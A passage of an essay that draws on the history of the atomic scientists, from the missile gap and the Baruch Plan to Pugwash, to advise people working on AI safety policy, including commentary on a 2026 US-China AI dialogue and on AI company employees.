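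In 1961 he saw a new estimate, based on better intelligence, that the Soviet Union had four such missiles. The United States had about forty. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but had decided against building a large force of the early models. The Americans had expanded their force to close a gap that didn't exist. The new estimate was classified above top secret, so most people who had believed in the gap couldn't see the evidence against it.

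### Checking whether a race is real

The researcher Haydn Belfield concludes from both episodes that people who work on AI risk should make sure a rival is really racing before they call for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. He argues that well-meaning experts twice mistakenly believed a rival was racing, and that the main result was that dangerous weapons were developed sooner.

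Belfield's advice is good, but he probably gives the Einstein letter too much weight. The letter led to a committee that did very little, and it was mainly a British report in 1941 that persuaded the United States to pursue the bomb in earnest. British scientists were afraid of Germany too, so the mistaken belief in a race still mattered even if the letter didn't. The two cases also don't show that races are usually imaginary. American officials later made the opposite mistake and assumed that the Soviet Union was many years away from an atomic bomb, and its first test, in 1949, surprised most of them.

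A rival's progress is easier to see in AI than it was with the bomb. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish models that anyone can test, and officials can track chip sales. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says that China has ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, and that its own chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He was defending his government's export policy, so his estimate needs independent checking.

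Outsiders can't see models that a company hasn't released, or what a government intends to do with them. In the 1950s, analysts misjudged both the number of Soviet missiles and Soviet intentions. Similarly, if a Chinese company has a model nearly as good as the best American ones, that doesn't prove that the Chinese government has a crash programme to build a decisive system. Hatz finds that scholars tend to avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many peaceful uses.

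American AI companies, however, are plainly racing one another, and better intelligence won't change that, so Belfield's lesson doesn't tell them what to do next. Hatz summarises a 2022 study in which Stafford and colleagues found that technology races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched, and that spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages a competitor to deploy an immature system sooner.

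### Three attempts before Hiroshima

Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and negotiate international control before an arms race began. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for openness and some guarantee of common security, but it didn't specify who would inspect what. Churchill angrily rejected the idea. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic, but according to CERN Courier, the two leaders signed a note in September rejecting it and agreed to have Bohr watched. Einstein then suggested approaching leading scientists in other countries directly. Bohr thought they should obey the wartime security rules.

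Szilard was less patient with official channels. He got Einstein to sign another letter to Roosevelt in March 1945, but Roosevelt died before seeing it. Szilard then got an appointment at the White House through Kansas City acquaintances of the new president, Harry Truman. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, Byrnes saw the bomb as a way to satisfy Congress and intimidate Stalin. Byrnes wrote afterwards that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me".

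In June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed the Franck Report, named after their committee's chairman, the physicist James Franck. They warned of a nuclear arms race and recommended demonstrating the bomb somewhere uninhabited before using it on a Japanese city. The committee advising Truman on the bomb rejected a demonstration. In July Szilard circulated a petition to the president, and the Nuclear Museum counts 68 signatures on the final version. Others signed a version at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. One scientist there recalls in Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that they had been meeting to discuss the bomb's political consequences. The petition probably never reached Truman. Groves later looked for evidence to punish Szilard, and even asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had revealed secrets, but he found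 nothing he could use.

Scientists disagreed, and officials listened to the ones the government had appointed. Truman's committee had its own scientific panel of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, which recommended using the bomb directly.

### Whether influence requires office

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis concluded from these failures that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. Bohr and Szilard failed despite their prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people.

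In his essay for Palladium, Lerangis contrasts Szilard with Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research. Bush moved to Washington before the war to learn how the government worked. In 1940 he won over the military, Congress and Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, then got the president to approve a new research agency in under ten minutes. Bush later admitted this was a grab for power outside the usual channels. Once in charge, he insisted that everyone else use those channels, and told Lawrence that he was "running the show".

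Bush's success supports a weaker version of the thesis, that advisers need allies, a definite plan and an understanding of the institution they are trying to influence. It doesn't support the strong version, because Roosevelt made the decision and Bush only persuaded him.

But Bush's request was also easier to grant. He offered a president who expected war a better way to develop weapons, while Bohr and Szilard wanted governments to give up an advantage. Bush later made a similar request to theirs. In September 1944 he and James Conant recommended sharing scientific information and creating international inspections, and in November 1945 Bush proposed a series of steps that would end with the United States giving up its bombs. Byrnes adopted a modified version, partly because he had found that the bomb didn't help him negotiate with the Soviets. Bush got much further inside the government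 than Szilard had, but international control still failed.

### The campaign for civilian control

Scientists without government office had their clearest success in a different dispute, over civilian control of atomic energy. In October 1945 the army backed the May-Johnson bill, which many scientists feared would leave the military in charge. Between October and December about thirty of them went to Washington, where they met politicians, gave interviews and explained atomic energy to a public that had only just heard of it. Szilard was among the most active. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, which Groves suspected Szilard had written. Congress passed an amended version in 1946.

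The scientists didn't get everything they wanted. They won civilian control, but not control by scientists, and the law kept strict secrecy rules and gave the military a formal advisory role. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 had increased support for the army's side. Senators and officials had their own reasons to resist the army, so the scientists can't take all the credit for civilian control.

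Still, the campaign is good evidence against the strong version of Burja and Lerangis's thesis. Before Hiroshima, a handful of men made the decisions in secret, and Szilard couldn't speak publicly. Afterwards, Congress had to vote in public on a particular bill. Legislators needed someone to explain the subject, and the scientists were famous. The scientists could also offer McMahon's bill as an alternative, rather than only oppose the army's.

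### The Baruch Plan

The same scientists helped write the most detailed American proposal for international control. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included Oppenheimer, who taught the others the basic physics and drafted much of the proposal.

Their report, published in March, argued that inspections weren't enough, because a country that owned uranium mines and enrichment plants could always use them secretly. It proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would gradually hand over its own materials and plants. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness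 and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied a few days later with a plan of his own.

| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The UN authority owns them | The authority manages the dangerous ones and licenses or inspects the rest | Countries keep them |
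| Early steps | Create the authority and begin transferring facilities | Survey raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | Ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months |
| Violations | Openness gives other countries warning | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not settled | No veto on atomic matters | Veto stays |

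The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until much later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn partway through with little loss. America's allies could also have outvoted the Soviet Union, which would have had no veto of its own. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect defeated it.

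Baruch's changes made the plan less attractive to the Soviet Union, but the original would probably have failed too. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other, and Stalin already had a bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

The original plan also had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer suggested mixing reactor fuel with another isotope of the same element to make it useless in bombs, so that countries could safely run their own power stations. Groves and several scientists soon objected that this was impractical, and they were right. Someone designing an AI treaty could make a similar mistake by relying on tamper-proof safeguards for published models before anyone has shown that such safeguards exist.

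### Zaidi and Dafoe's advice to experts

Zaidi and Dafoe want technical experts to help write policy from the beginning, and suggest that this may be more valuable than doing a little extra research. They also recommend learning how politicians think. George Kennan of the State Department wrote that the atomic scientists were politically as innocent as small girls. After Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist".

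The atomic scientists often reacted too late. The spy scandal and Baruch's appointment both surprised them, and they had no effective response to either. An AI safety group could prepare for foreseeable crises, such as a serious accident or a leak that makes international cooperation look naive.

Supporters of a policy don't all need the same motives. Byrnes backed international control for practical reasons, and Zaidi and Dafoe think such supporters may be essential. But this kind of support can disappear when circumstances change, and public opinion can be confused. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans didn't want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country couldn't keep it for long.

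Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, so it can't show that ambitious agreements always fail. Their advice about preparation is better supported because it draws on many separate decisions from those years.

### What Pugwash achieved

Scientists who couldn't change their own governments' policies could still talk to one another. In July 1957, 22 of them from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a rich businessman, paid for the meeting, and Rotblat became secretary-general of the organisation that grew out of it. Participants came as individuals and talked in private, so they could explore ideas that their governments weren't ready to propose. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend, which limited their freedom but meant that officials in Moscow were likely to hear what they had learnt.

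Supporters often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed sealed, automatic earthquake recorders, known as "black boxes", that could detect underground tests with few visits by foreign inspectors. Khrushchev took up the idea, but the two governments couldn't agree on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed the next year left out underground tests, the kind that Pugwash's best-known proposal was meant to detect.

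Pugwash may still have helped by keeping scientists in contact and making an agreement seem possible. But the Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout also pushed leaders towards a treaty, and these influences are hard to separate. Open Philanthropy supported a case study of the conferences by the historian Paul Rubinson, published in its *History of Philanthropy* (2022), but a funder's interest in Pugwash as a model doesn't show that Pugwash caused the treaty.

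The conferences are more likely to have influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. American scientists spent years telling Soviet colleagues that such defences would lead each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier rejected this argument in 1967, but his government later signed the treaty. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts like these changed Soviet policy.

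### The US-China dialogue on AI

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China confirmed it the next day but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

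This is much closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to the Baruch Plan, because neither country has to hand anything over or let inspectors in. A channel could be useful if, for example, American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure and Beijing had to decide whether it was an attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked before the November summit what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. His examples included a stolen model and a market crash, which would need very different people to handle them.

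Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these methods is harder than setting up a hotline. Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, found that countries need a great deal of trust to share complex safety technology, because sharing it may reveal sensitive information. Sharing a good test for dangerous hacking abilities can likewise reveal what a country's own models can do.

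Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said this applied to "any military decisions" but then referred to major operations, so the agreement may not cover smaller ones.

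Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead, and that competition wouldn't affect the military agreement. But Chinese officials could come to see safety talks as a way to protect an American advantage if the talks always accompany new chip controls. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it saw the plan that way. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

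### When companies hold the technology

In 1945 the American government owned the atomic bombs and the factories that made them, and it employed most of the people who understood them. A physicist who wanted to change how the bomb was used had to persuade the president or someone close to him. Private companies build today's leading AI models, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep doing so whatever governments want. An agreement between the United States and China will therefore achieve little unless the companies follow it.

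This also means people can become decision-makers without holding public office. Lerangis wonders what would have happened if Szilard had run his own Manhattan Project. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they started companies partly because they thought AI was dangerous. They can decide how to test a model and when to release it, while Bohr and Szilard couldn't make such decisions about the bomb. But each new company adds a competitor, and its founders come to depend on investors who want it to grow.

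Employees of AI companies have more power than the Manhattan Project's scientists did, since they can take their skills to a rival. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. They were trying to restore a chief executive, though, and it isn't clear that as many would risk their jobs to delay a model. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for restraint, but its signatories didn't threaten to resign.

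People who leave AI companies can also say more than Rotblat could. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose valuable shares. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce such agreements. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the United States and China racing to build superhuman AI. Vice President JD Vance said the following month that he had read it. That is unusual access for an outsider, but a vivid warning about a race can also persuade officials to speed up, as the Einstein letter was meant to do.

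Legislators have also heard from company leaders, whose advice can change with their interests. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Legislators should also hear from people with similar expertise who have no financial stake in the decision.

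Such people can influence policy more through a specific bill than through a general hearing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Governors, children's charities and many others had opposed the ban, so AI researchers were only a small part of the campaign. As with civilian control of the atom, the victory was incomplete, because in December Trump signed an executive order intended to stop many of the same state laws.

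### Choosing where to stand

Joining an AI company makes most sense for someone whose work would make its models safer and who will have a say in decisions. But they may stay after their reason for joining disappears, as most of Rotblat's colleagues did. New employees can guard against this by writing down what would make them leave, such as evidence that the rival they feared isn't close, and showing it to a friend outside the company. If they keep changing the conditions, they are probably staying out of habit.

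One resignation seldom stops a project, and the company loses a person who might have objected to the next bad decision. Resigning is most useful when the person can explain publicly what went wrong. People who may need to speak out should read their contracts before they join. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover every concern.

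Private advice suits technical questions and proposals that an official already has some reason to like. Advisers should bring a detailed plan, which Bohr didn't have, and find allies among people who care about security or trade rather than AI safety. They should reconsider this approach if officials keep inviting them to meetings but never change a decision, or if secrecy rules prevent them from correcting a false claim about a rival.

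A public campaign works better when legislators have to vote on something definite, so organisers aren't ready to lobby in Washington until they can name the bill they want passed or the clause they want removed. Campaigning also takes time away from research and can make scientists look partisan, so organisers need people who enjoy politics.

Researchers can also keep meeting colleagues in rival countries, even when their governments are barely talking. These meetings cost little money and may produce ideas negotiators can use later, but the meetings can continue for years without affecting anything. Organisers should ask participants which official at home has read their proposals, and change the guest list if nobody can name one.
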